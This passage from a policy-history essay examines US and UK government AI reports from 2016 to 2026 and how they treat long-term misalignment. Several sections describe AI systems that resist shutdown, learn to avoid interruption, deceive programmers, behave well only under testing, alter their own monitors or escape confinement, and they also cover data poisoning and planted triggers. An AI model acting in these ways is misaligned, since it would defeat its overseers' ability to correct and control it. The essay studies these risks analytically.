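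Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could recognize that general AI was approaching, and the milestones came from their answers. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually and suggested watching for a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others thought AI relied on too many separate methods and suggested watching for a single method that could do the work of several. A third group pointed to specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. The report's example is a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then needs much less training to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

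These were sensible things to watch, but none of the three recommendations specifies what officials should do once a milestone, such as transfer learning, is reached. Industry's part was also voluntary. The report noted that commercial laboratories still published most of their findings in 2016, but warned that competition might make them more secretive and monitoring harder.

### Whether anyone kept watch

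OSTP had already announced in June 2016 that the subcommittee would monitor advances and technology milestones in AI, so Recommendation 10 was mainly a request to continue and to report its findings. The administration changed three months after the report came out. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris, the subcommittee's co-chair, gives July 31, 2017 as the end of the subcommittee's charter. The slides mention milestones in their summary of the 2016 report, but the page on the subcommittee's own work is about coordinating research, with topics such as testing, reliability and privacy.

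In May 2018 the new administration set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence above the subcommittee. Its charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists five functions: coordinating research planning, advising on priorities, encouraging programs that help competitiveness and jobs, improving access to federal data and computing, and working with other committees on clearing documents. None mentions milestones or general AI. The subcommittee survived in some form, since Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) describes it as the group that would handle implementation.

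Members of the Select Committee discussed how to track agencies' progress in carrying out the federal research plan, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). The later *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, covers agencies' investments and achievements. An official could learn from these documents what the government was doing about AI, but much less about how near general AI was.

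Recommendation 10 asked for reports to senior officials, but judging by the public record from 2017 to 2019, this work seems to have lapsed. Two House subcommittees held a hearing to understand the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general AI, according to the hearing's charter, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018). However, the reports could have stayed inside the government, and intelligence agencies may also have followed progress abroad without announcing it.

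Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, found that governments still did not use measures of AI systematically, and that convening experts was too ad hoc and slow. They argued that officials would often not know which experts to convene, or on what subject, unless someone was continuously measuring progress. Their proposal drew on published research, benchmarks and commercially available products, and they did not ask for access to companies' private work. *The Closing Window*, written five years later, calls for mandatory reports from AI developers on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

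The closest match to Recommendations 10 and 11 came nine years later. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) records that a defense law enacted in December 2025 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense, with a report due to Congress by January 31, 2027. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by an advocacy group, the committee will study timelines for general AI and rivals' progress toward it.

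A measure similar to Recommendation 12 followed in 2026, when a presidential order asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the small federal office that assesses new AI systems had stopped publishing its research. By then, the public had to worry about secrecy in the government offices overseeing AI as well as the corporate secrecy that the drafters had feared in 2016.

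That office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The forecasts ten years later

The White House report's opening letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed people's broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. On page 7, the report attributes a similar view, that general AI is at least decades away, to a consensus of private-sector experts. Some of the people who wrote to OSTP agreed. Sven Koenig, writing for the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, said that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen.

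The report's footnotes show less agreement. In one, expert opinion ranges from 2030, then only 14 years off, to centuries away. In a survey also cited in the report, half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

Another footnote cites a large review that found technology forecasts with horizons beyond 10 years were rarely better than coin flips, and a study of 95 predictions about AI, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years regardless of when they were made. The report treats this history as a warning against excessive optimism. That warning was justified: Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within a decade was about 30 years too early. But a confident forecast that something will *not* happen for 20 years is also a long-range forecast, so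 the evidence supported a wide range of dates better than it supported "very unlikely".

The forecast runs until October 2036 and has not yet been proven wrong. People can still dispute whether the best models of 2026 meet the report's definition of general AI. These models outperform most people at much expert work in mathematics, programming and other fields, but do worse at some kinds of judgment. Still, the gap between ordinary commercial AI and general AI is no longer the "broad chasm" that the report described.

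The remark about little headway described past research fairly but was a poor guide to the future. A footnote attributes the slow progress to the apparent need to develop separate methods for each application, which made it infeasible to generalize from any one solution. But the general-purpose models of 2026 came largely from a narrow task, predicting the next word in a text. Developers trained larger networks on more text and found that one model could translate, summarize, write programs and answer questions about medicine. They then improved these abilities with further training, including reinforcement learning.

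The workshop researchers' milestones did better than the forecast. A single model can now translate Chinese into French and write poetry in Russian, and one general method has replaced many of the specialized ones the second group wanted unified. Garris's table contrasts narrow AI systems, which learn from thousands of labeled examples and cannot transfer their knowledge to other tasks, with general ones, which learn from a few examples or from unstructured data and carry knowledge into new domains. Garris wrote "Future AI?" under the general column, which on both points describes the language models of 2026 better than the narrow column does.

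The housecleaning robot needs hands as well as knowledge, so someone who watched only for that milestone could have missed most of the progress language models made.

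## The American research plans of 2016 and 2019

The White House report on AI policy came out in the same week as its companion, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. CRA (2016), an association of computing researchers, noted that the research plan "received less press". The plan went further than the policy report on long-term misalignment. The last paragraph of its fourth strategy, on safety and security, calls for research on the safety of systems that can rewrite their own software.

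The policy report cites a consensus that general AI is at least decades away, but the research plan says that most AI researchers held this view and that there was "no general consensus". The plan's wording better fits the wide range of forecasts in the policy report's footnotes.

The plan also drew a different conclusion from the long wait, that general AI would take a sustained research effort. It pointed out that the World Wide Web and deep learning both grew out of work from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to produce results. This was an argument for research on what AI can do, but it is also a reason to start safety research long before general AI is close, if that research is equally slow.

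### Four sources of danger

Strategy 4 begins with the principle that, before an AI system comes into widespread use, people need assurance that it will operate safely, securely and "in a controlled manner". It then lists four things that make this hard.

Complex environments have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so a system may encounter conditions its designers never considered. This is the "open world" described in the policy report. Emergent behavior can appear when a system keeps learning after deployment without supervision. For example, a customer-service program that passed its tests in January might learn by June to hang up on difficult callers. The list includes human-machine interaction because people respond to the same system in different ways. One nurse may check every alarm from a patient monitor, while another has learned to ignore them.

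The last item, goal misspecification, is the closest to long-term misalignment. The plan defines it as a mismatch between the goals a programmer puts into a system and the goals the programmer intended, and explains that human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions. Soares and colleagues had started from the same mismatch in *Corrigibility*, but they also argued that a capable system would have a reason to protect the wrong goal. The plan does not make that argument.

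The plan credits its list to J. Bornstein's March 2015 conference presentation on the Defense Department's plans for autonomous systems. Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* more than a year later. The official American term for a wrong objective therefore seems to have come from defense engineering, not from the debate over Bostrom's book, and an engineer could take the problem seriously without having an opinion about superintelligence.

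The plan's definition covers only goals that someone programs. But today's language models get most of their behavior from training, and a model may pick up a goal that nobody wrote down, even if the training rewarded the right things. The nearest category in the plan is emergent behavior, which the plan limits to learning after deployment.

The drafters added a footnote listing four works for further reading on safety: the papers by Amodei and colleagues and by Russell and colleagues, an article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concerns about AI, and "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk: a survey", by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, whose names appear incorrectly as "K. S.; R. Yampolsky". The drafters had clearly come across the literature on catastrophic risk, but in Strategy 4 the word "catastrophic" appears only in the footnotes.

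### Systems that rewrite themselves

The paragraph "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" is only two sentences long. The first raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. For example, a system might improve its own learning method, and the improved version might then find further improvements. This makes testing less informative, because people may have tested the first version but be relying on the fiftieth. The second sentence calls for four lines of research.

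A self-monitoring architecture checks whether a system's behavior still matches its human designers' original goals. Strategy 3, on ethics, describes a similar two-tier design in which a separate monitor assesses the operational AI's actions. Any such check needs a statement of the designers' goals for comparison. If that statement contains the same mistake as the system's own goal, the monitor will not detect it. A system that can change its own software might also change the monitor.

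Confinement means isolating a system while people evaluate it, for example on computers with no internet connection. Researchers who wrote about confinement worried that a system might escape on its own. The plan's phrase, "preventing the release of systems", could also refer to people releasing one too early. Confinement gives people time to run tests, but it does not make the tests reliable. A system that behaves well until nobody can interfere with it, which was the worst case Soares and colleagues described, would pass them.

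Value learning, one of the topics in the letter from Bostrom that MIRI excerpted, would spare programmers from writing down everything that users want. It is hard because people's behavior is an imperfect guide to their wishes. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may want more videos or help going to bed, and the viewing record is consistent with either.

The last line of research is on "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification". The aim is to prove mathematically that a system will have the same goals after it rewrites itself. This would protect against goals that drift by accident over many revisions, but it would also preserve a wrong goal. Bostrom had argued that a capable system would try to keep its present goal anyway. If so, programmers also need a way to change the goal when they discover a mistake.

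The paragraph does not call for research on that. Bostrom's letter had also listed interruptibility, the off-switch problem, but the plan omits it. The nearest thing in Strategy 4 is a passage about trust, according to which people tend to trust complex systems that are "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control. The passage gives the manual controls of vehicles as an example, which does not involve a system that might have a reason to resist.

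The drafters also narrowed the problem by tying it to self-modification. But in the off-switch model of Soares and colleagues, a system can have an incentive to deceive its programmers even if it never rewrites its code. An official who relied on the plan might conclude that value alignment could wait until recursive self-improvement was near.

The research plan treats self-improving machines as a technical problem, with topics that researchers could propose projects on, whereas the policy report places them in a "dystopian vision" that should have little impact on policy. Strategy 4 of the plan also lists long-term safety among the areas that need more investment, along with explainability, trust, verification and validation, and protection against attacks. It does not specify how much funding any of these should get or which agency should provide it.

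### What commenters asked for in 2018

In September 2018 the government asked the public how to update the plan and gave them one month to answer. The NITRD (2018) list of responses has 46 entries, compared with the 161 responses OSTP received in 2016. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute all responded in 2016, but none of them is on the 2018 list. The officials revising the plan therefore heard much less from the people most worried about long-term misalignment.

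*Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a staff memo from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, summarizes 42 of the responses. It lists nine prominent themes, including data bias, faster use of AI, removing government impediments, and more attention to ethics, but long-term safety is not among them. The memo came after the updated plan, so it does not show how the plan's drafters weighed the responses. Their own summary is similar, though, and mentions fairness, transparency, datasets, the workforce, and partnerships with companies.

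A few commenters did raise safety. OpenAI, a company founded to build general AI safely, asked the government to prioritize AI safety research. Jack Clark, who sent OpenAI's response, had spoken to Congress about the subject that April. In written testimony, Clark (2018) explained safety in the language of accidents. He warned that new systems make mistakes that seem "alien" to their developers and might cause accidents, and suggested that safety research could deal with some of these problems.

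The privacy group EPIC (2018) proposed a "termination obligation", which, as NSCAI summarizes it, would require institutions to shut down an AI system that people could no longer control. Of the summarized responses, this came closest to the off-switch problem, but it assumes that the institution can still shut the system down. Soares and colleagues had asked how to build a system that people would still be able to shut down.

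AAAI (2018) mostly repeated what it had told OSTP two years before, including its call for AI Safety Engineering and its description of Bostrom's 2014 book as "recent". But it also asked for methods to keep systems within safety limits as they learn after deployment, and suggested that AI could monitor other AI systems for dangerous behavior and shut them down safely.

Others worried more that the government would hold AI back. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told OSTP in 2016 that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". In *Request for Information Response* (Hagemann, 2018), he called the research plan a commendable step forward. According to NSCAI's summary, the center wanted the plan to add an eighth strategy to deal with legal and regulatory barriers to AI.

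The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, made the most practical criticism. It objected that the plan presented its strategies as ideals for agencies to consider. MITRE wanted specific outcomes, with a lead agency for each, regular progress reports, and a check that agencies' budgets supported them. These requirements would have mattered especially for value alignment. Many companies and agencies had their own reasons to work on security or medical AI, but few had an immediate use for research on systems that rewrite themselves.

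### The update of 2019

The new edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), appeared in June. According to its opening letter, nobody had asked to remove any of the seven strategies. The plan keeps them all and adds an eighth, on partnerships between the government and others. The letter also states that the plan does not define specific research agendas for agencies, so MITRE did not get the change it wanted.

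Strategy 4 of the 2019 plan keeps most of the 2016 text and adds a new passage at the start, headed "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". "Trustworthy" was becoming the usual official word that year. The paragraph on value alignment is still at the end of the strategy, word for word. The footnote on safety still lists the same four works, all from 2016 or earlier, with the names of Sotala and Yampolskiy corrected. The value alignment paragraph probably survived because the drafters were adding to the old plan instead of rewriting it, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone in the new administration cared about the subject.

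The new passage starts from the observation that people had learned more about how to make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". It gives a type of attack for each:

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the system misjudges it, such as a pair of glasses with a pattern that makes a camera identify the wearer as someone else.
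- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, perhaps by labeling malicious software as harmless.
- In model inversion, the attacker uses a finished model's answers to reconstruct private information from its training data, such as a patient's record.

Technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive", according to the plan. All three need an attacker, so Amodei and colleagues would have classed them as security problems, not accidents. Goal misspecification, which needs no attacker, stayed in the list of four dangers, but the new material at the front of the strategy was mostly about attackers.

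This emphasis was reasonable because researchers had demonstrated these attacks on real systems, whereas recursive self-improvement was still hypothetical in 2019. Some of the new passage also applies to more capable systems, since it calls for safe methods of evaluating, deploying and containing AI that scale with its capability and complexity. The 2019 plan partly follows AAAI in saying that AI can borrow safety engineering from other fields, but adds that problems specific to AI will need new techniques. It does not adopt AAAI's claim that losing control of AI is "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems.

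A sidebar lists what agencies had done for Strategy 4 since 2016. It includes guidance on automated vehicles, a sentence from the Pentagon's AI strategy, and three research programs. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced two of the programs in December 2018. SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) was meant to protect models against attacks that extract private training data, and TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was meant to detect hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed in February 2019 with GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which was meant to develop defenses against deceptive inputs. The three programs match the three kinds of attack fairly closely.

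The sidebar lists no program on value alignment or on any of the four lines of research in the old paragraph. It covers only a selection of recent efforts, so agencies may have funded such work without listing it there. Some security research could also help with long-term safety. An attacker can plant a trigger, an input that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. A tool that finds such triggers might help to find a model that had learned to behave well only during tests. But the search would be harder, because nobody would have planted the behavior and investigators would not know what kind of trigger to look for.

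### Later editions

The 2016 plan's wording on value alignment was still useful to people outside government in 2022, because an organization can make a better case for funding a topic if it can cite the government's own plan. When officials asked for comments on another update that year, GCRI (2022), a research institute that studies global catastrophic risks, quoted a line from the 2016 plan calling value alignment an open research area and agreed that it was an important one.

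The Biden administration published an expanded edition in 2023. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that each edition has reflected the priorities of the administration in office. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 edition. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) gives the aim as securing America's position as the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, with a plan covering the next three to five years. A plan that short leaves little room for the argument that safety research may need decades, unless officials believe very capable systems are only a few years away.

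ITIF, a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, wanted the new plan to focus on getting AI to work for Americans. IAPS, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, warned in its comment that more autonomous systems "may become deceptive or even misaligned". Unlike the 2016 plan, it did not make this risk conditional on self-modification. IAPS had also surveyed experts on which of 105 areas of reliability and security research were the most promising for the government to fund.

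The White House promised a new research plan in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. The Action Plan calls for work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and robustness, and says the research plan should prioritize them. It argues that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to rely on in defense and other work where lives are at stake. This research could help with long-term misalignment, but the Action Plan justifies it as a way to make models perform dependably.

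A year later the new plan had apparently not come out. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, most likely this one.

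## The British parliamentary inquiries of 2016 to 2018

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a general report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, on October 12, 2016, the same date that appears on the White House report. Its inquiry had begun in March, after the government was unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. Its call for evidence covered jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues.

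Long-term risk came up in the first question of the first hearing, when the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked how far the technology had really got. Three of the 67 submissions came from organizations concerned with humanity's survival or from groups that included them, and others came from individual researchers in the same field. The report that followed has one paragraph on general AI, in its introduction.

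### Working "as intended"

The report covers safety in paragraphs 39 to 42, starting from the principle that people need to know AI is "operating as intended" and does not behave in unwanted or unpredictable ways, "either by accident or maliciously". The committee proposed the same remedy, verification and validation, for both accidents and deliberate interference. It quoted a joint response in which AAAI and UKCRC, a British committee of computing researchers, called for developers to prove, test and measure a system's safety before deploying it.

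Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society at the May hearing, explained that engineers can prove two kinds of property about software that stays the same, if they are willing to pay for the tools. A safety property means that a bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that a good thing eventually does. For an elevator, they might prove that the doors never open between floors and that every call is eventually answered.

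A proof about a program goes out of date when the program keeps learning, because learning changes the program. The committee quoted three sources on this problem. A network of robotics researchers called verification of such systems "extremely challenging", the government's innovation agency knew of no clear path to it, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University wrote that the traditional methods could not be extended to cover it. Jennings told the members that nobody really knew how to do it in general and that it needed basic research.

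Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for AAAI, wanted a method for finding exactly which element of a system had failed, so that developers could retrain it. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, said developers lacked such a method because researchers had competed to get slightly better results on well-defined tasks, such as classifying images, and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal.

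The committee explained clearly why testing was hard, and in one respect its account was better than the White House's. The American report attributed most of the difficulty to moving a system from the laboratory to the open world. The British witnesses added that the system itself may change after the move. But they mostly assumed that people could state what they intended. The committee asked how to check a system against its purpose, but barely considered what happens if someone specifies that purpose wrongly.

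Paragraph 42 comes closest to discussing long-term misalignment. As an example of progress, the committee mentioned that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The White House report's section on safety contains nothing like this.

The committee took the example from a BBC news story and did not explain why a system would learn to avoid interruption. The researchers, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and takes it inside. With invented numbers, a trip outside might earn 10 points and sorting 6. If people interrupt half the trips,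 and interrupted trips earn nothing, a trip earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this. In Q-learning, a common method, the system estimates an action's value by assuming it can make the best available choices afterward, instead of averaging over what happened when people stepped in. The robot would still value the trip at 10 points and have no reason to treat people with switches as a hazard. This works for a system that learns from being interrupted, but it does not by itself address the case that Soares and colleagues had modeled, in which a system already understands the switch and plans around it.

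The same paragraph cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a paper on potential safety challenges and how to engineer systems that operate safely and reliably. The committee named one of the paper's five problems, safe exploration, in an annex about a visit three members made to DeepMind on June 6.

The committee presented both pieces of research as progress in checking software, which made them look like parts of a familiar engineering task, but neither was really about verification. A reliable off switch is most useful when verification has failed, and Amodei and colleagues focused mostly on systems that would perfectly meet a badly written specification.

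### What Cotton-Barratt told the committee

The second panel on May 24 included Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Readers can compare his answers in the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), with what the committee later printed.

An exchange with the first panel had already made the subject slightly embarrassing. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, apologized before asking "the 'Terminator' question", about a weapons system that becomes self-aware and turns on people. Rob Buckingham, a roboticist, warned against going down "the sci-fi route" and missing the effects on jobs and growth. Jennings thought that no one in the room would be troubled by such a system in their lifetime. When Stringer asked whether it might happen later, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that the future was hard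 to predict, and that using the technology well and regulating it properly would prevent those scenarios. Nelson's answer assumed that regulators would know how to control such a system, which was what Stringer wanted to find out.

When Blackwood asked how close general-purpose machines were, Cotton-Barratt cited surveys of people who worked on AI. On average, they gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving within the 2020s. Blackwood repeated the 10 percent figure to the next witness, but the report omits all of these figures. Paragraph 6 refers to a "continuing debate" about when general AI might arrive and whether it is possible at all, followed by a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever".

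That paragraph is accurate, and the committee had reasons to be cautious about the surveys. Cotton-Barratt conceded that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. At the second hearing, on June 28, Osborne called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect", and the other witnesses on that panel broadly agreed (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). But a member of parliament who read only the report would not have learned that any expert had estimated the probability of such AI, or that the estimate for the next 15 years was as high as one in ten.

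Other answers took on a different meaning in the report. Asked about research on ethics, Cotton-Barratt spoke specifically about "more general and powerful artificial intelligence", which "deserves attention" even if it is decades off because it could transform society. The committee cited this answer in paragraph 59, where it wrote that some effects of AI might be decades away but others, such as driverless cars, had already arrived. It concluded that the ethical and legal issues in its chapter, which included bias, privacy and liability, deserved attention now. The committee had used an argument for starting early on a distant problem to support dealing with present ones.

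Cotton-Barratt had described "a small but growing research community looking into these questions", meaning how to get good outcomes rather than bad ones from very powerful AI. In paragraph 65, the committee again changed the subject, applying the words to "good robotics and AI governance practices". It then praised the Oxford and Cambridge centers as proof of Britain's intellectual leadership, without saying what they were leading in. The only clue was the name of one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

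On transparency, the committee quoted Cotton-Barratt several times and mostly fairly. It supported a push for "meaningful transparency" and argued that patients might distrust a diagnosis that nobody could explain. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but also wanted transparency because better tools for understanding how a system reaches its decisions would let people give autonomy to "even very advanced systems" with more confidence. Blackwood then asked whether it was too early for this research or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt thought the main problem was too few people. With most technologies it would be too early, because research gets easier once there is something to work on, but Cotton-Barratt thought this one might change so much that it was worth designing ahead.

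The committee left out three of Cotton-Barratt's points entirely:

- Chris Green, a Conservative member, asked how to bring about "value alignment" between AI systems and people's moral codes. Cotton-Barratt called this the key question for many researchers who worried about the long term, because systems might become too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did.
- Cotton-Barratt advised legislators not to try to settle long-term questions yet, but to write today's rules so that they would still work if systems improved radically, since rules tend to stick.
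- In a closing answer, Cotton-Barratt noted that reasonable people disagreed about whether aligning machines with human interests would be easy or hard, and warned against assuming that it would be easy.

The committee could easily have included the advice about durable rules. For example, a rule might let a company run an automated system as long as an employee can check each decision. That works when the system makes ten decisions an hour, but not when it makes ten thousand, and by then many companies may depend on the system. The committee concluded instead that it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulation, which is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's advice but gives legislators much less guidance.

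The members who approved the report had heard the points it left out. All five who attended the approval meeting on September 13, including Green, had been at the May hearing. But Blackwood, who had asked most of the questions about general AI, had left the committee in July, and Stringer was not at the September meeting. Tania Mathias took over as interim chair. In a press release reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Mathias contrasted the "narrow and specific roles" of current AI with the robots of *Star Wars*.

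### A commission without the long view

The written evidence contained a fuller case for looking ahead. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, submitted evidence on long-term issues only. He began *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* with the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 Good took an existing estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be hugely good or hugely bad.

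Price argued that companies and governments would keep moving toward such machines because each step would be valuable in itself. Nobody could predict the date, since it depended on discoveries not yet made. The government therefore could not settle the matter with one decisive intervention and would need to keep watching. Price recommended a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser that would focus "explicitly on long-term issues" from the start, because short-term concerns would otherwise always push them aside.

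Several groups proposed something similar. In a joint submission, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied organizations asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock had chaired the inquiry in the early 1980s that led to Britain's system for regulating in vitro fertilization. Peers still cited the inquiry as a model in a debate on superintelligent AI in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Nesta, an innovation charity, wanted a Machine Intelligence Commission, and its chief executive complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

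The committee agreed, and its main recommendation on ethics and law was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. But it did not give the commission the focus Price had asked for. The report cites Price's evidence once, in a footnote, for the statement that general AI does not exist yet. It also cites the joint submission once, for the Warnock idea. The committee used evidence from the Global Priorities Project, one of the allied organizations, on whether new jobs would replace old ones and on AlphaGo's strange winning move.

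Two phrases in the recommendation could still reflect the long-term evidence. The commission was to examine "recent and potential developments in AI" and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The first phrase is broad enough to cover general AI or the next year's driverless cars. The second is more surprising, because a limit on the progression of AI goes further than anything in the White House report. It may have come from the comparison with Warnock, whose best-known proposal was to ban research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilization. The report doesn't explain which limits the members had in mind, and the phrase seems at odds with their view that sector-wide regulation was premature. At most, the recommendation would have allowed a commission to consider long-term misalignment if its members wanted to.

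The committee also used a narrow working description of AI, as software that "specializes in a single area or task". It took this from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), a submission on behalf of the futurist think tank Transpolitica. The committee said the description applied to AI "as it currently stands", but a chapter on the ethics of such software had no obvious place for a discussion of general-purpose systems.

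The committee's choices had some justification. It held two hearings on topics ranging from nuclear decommissioning to school lessons, and most witnesses wanted to talk about skills and investment. Alan Winfield, a roboticist whose evidence the committee used on other points, argued in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance* that many public fears were misplaced and gave jobs and privacy as examples of genuine ones. The committee quoted Hawking's warning against dismissing the subject and then hardly returned to it. It could have repeated Winfield's argument, or the one in the White House report, so that readers could judge it.

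The government's reply appeared on January 16, 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, about five weeks after the usual 60-day deadline. The Turing Institute had already written to the committee in October about the proposed commission. No such commission followed. The closest equivalent was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers announced in November 2017 to advise on the use of data and AI. Price would probably have wanted more, but Cotton-Barratt might not have objected at the time. When asked in May 2016 whether AI needed an ethics council separate from the one planned for data science, Cotton-Barratt thought that data science was "about the right level" for now and that the question might need revisiting in a few years.

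In November 2016, between the committee's report and the reply, the Government Office for Science, which supports the Chief Scientific Adviser, published *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*. The paper was an introduction for officials, and it explained that using AI means, to some degree, setting an outcome and letting a program find its own way there. That description shows why a badly chosen outcome is dangerous, since the program may reach it in a way that nobody would have accepted. The paper focused mainly on whether decisions about people would be fair, explainable and respectful of privacy.

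### The Lords and the "mundane" risks

On June 29, 2017, the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. Unlike the Commons committee, it took a position on superintelligence. Its members wrote that they had discussed machines far more capable than people, as well as a world without work, but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

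The committee's members had plenty of chances to hear from people concerned about long-term AI risks. Three weeks after the committee's appointment, two informal groups of parliamentarians held a joint meeting on the subject. The chair was Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and member of the Lords who had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Price. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the evening's question was how to make AI safe for humans. The speakers included Bostrom and Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House subcommittee.

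The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the skeptical case in a separate talk to a parliamentary group that September. Bryson (2017) argued in *250 words of advice on AI policy to UK* that intelligence is a physical process that takes time, space and energy. Even short games of chess can unfold in more ways than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer could work through them all. She concluded that fears of a "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) were misplaced.

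Bryson's point is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become all-knowing overnight. It has less bearing on whether machines can become much better than people, because they do not need to search everything to do so. The Commons report gives an example from chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. By 2009 Pocket Fritz played at a higher level while searching fewer than 20,000 a second. Better methods had cut the computation by a factor of about 10,000. A system might also become capable enough to resist correction while still far below any physical limit.

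The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also sent written evidence. The first section of *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) covered AI's benefits and argued that the peers should care about how those benefits were distributed as well as how large they were. Opening with benefits was probably sensible for an organization with "existential risk" in its name, since it showed the peers that its researchers were not simply alarmed. It also put first the ordinary policy questions that the committee had been appointed to answer. CSER's *Lords AI committee written evidence* notes that its sister center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also made a submission.

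The committee heard from many witnesses with practical concerns, including the investors, health charities and privacy campaigners listed in UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume*. Three journalists, Andrew Orlowski, Rory Cellan-Jones and Sarah O'Connor, answered questions 9 to 17, near the start of the inquiry. The peers seem to have been interested early on in how AI in the news differed from AI in use, and they draw the same contrast in their sentence about mundane risks.

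The White House had argued that superintelligence was far away and that the right policies would be almost the same with or without it, and both claims can be tested. The Lords' sentence contrasts "real" risks with superintelligence, which sounds like a claim about whether the danger exists rather than when it might arrive. But a risk can be unlikely and distant and still be real. The sentence would have been easier to defend if the peers had written that mundane risks were the ones a government could do most about in 2018.

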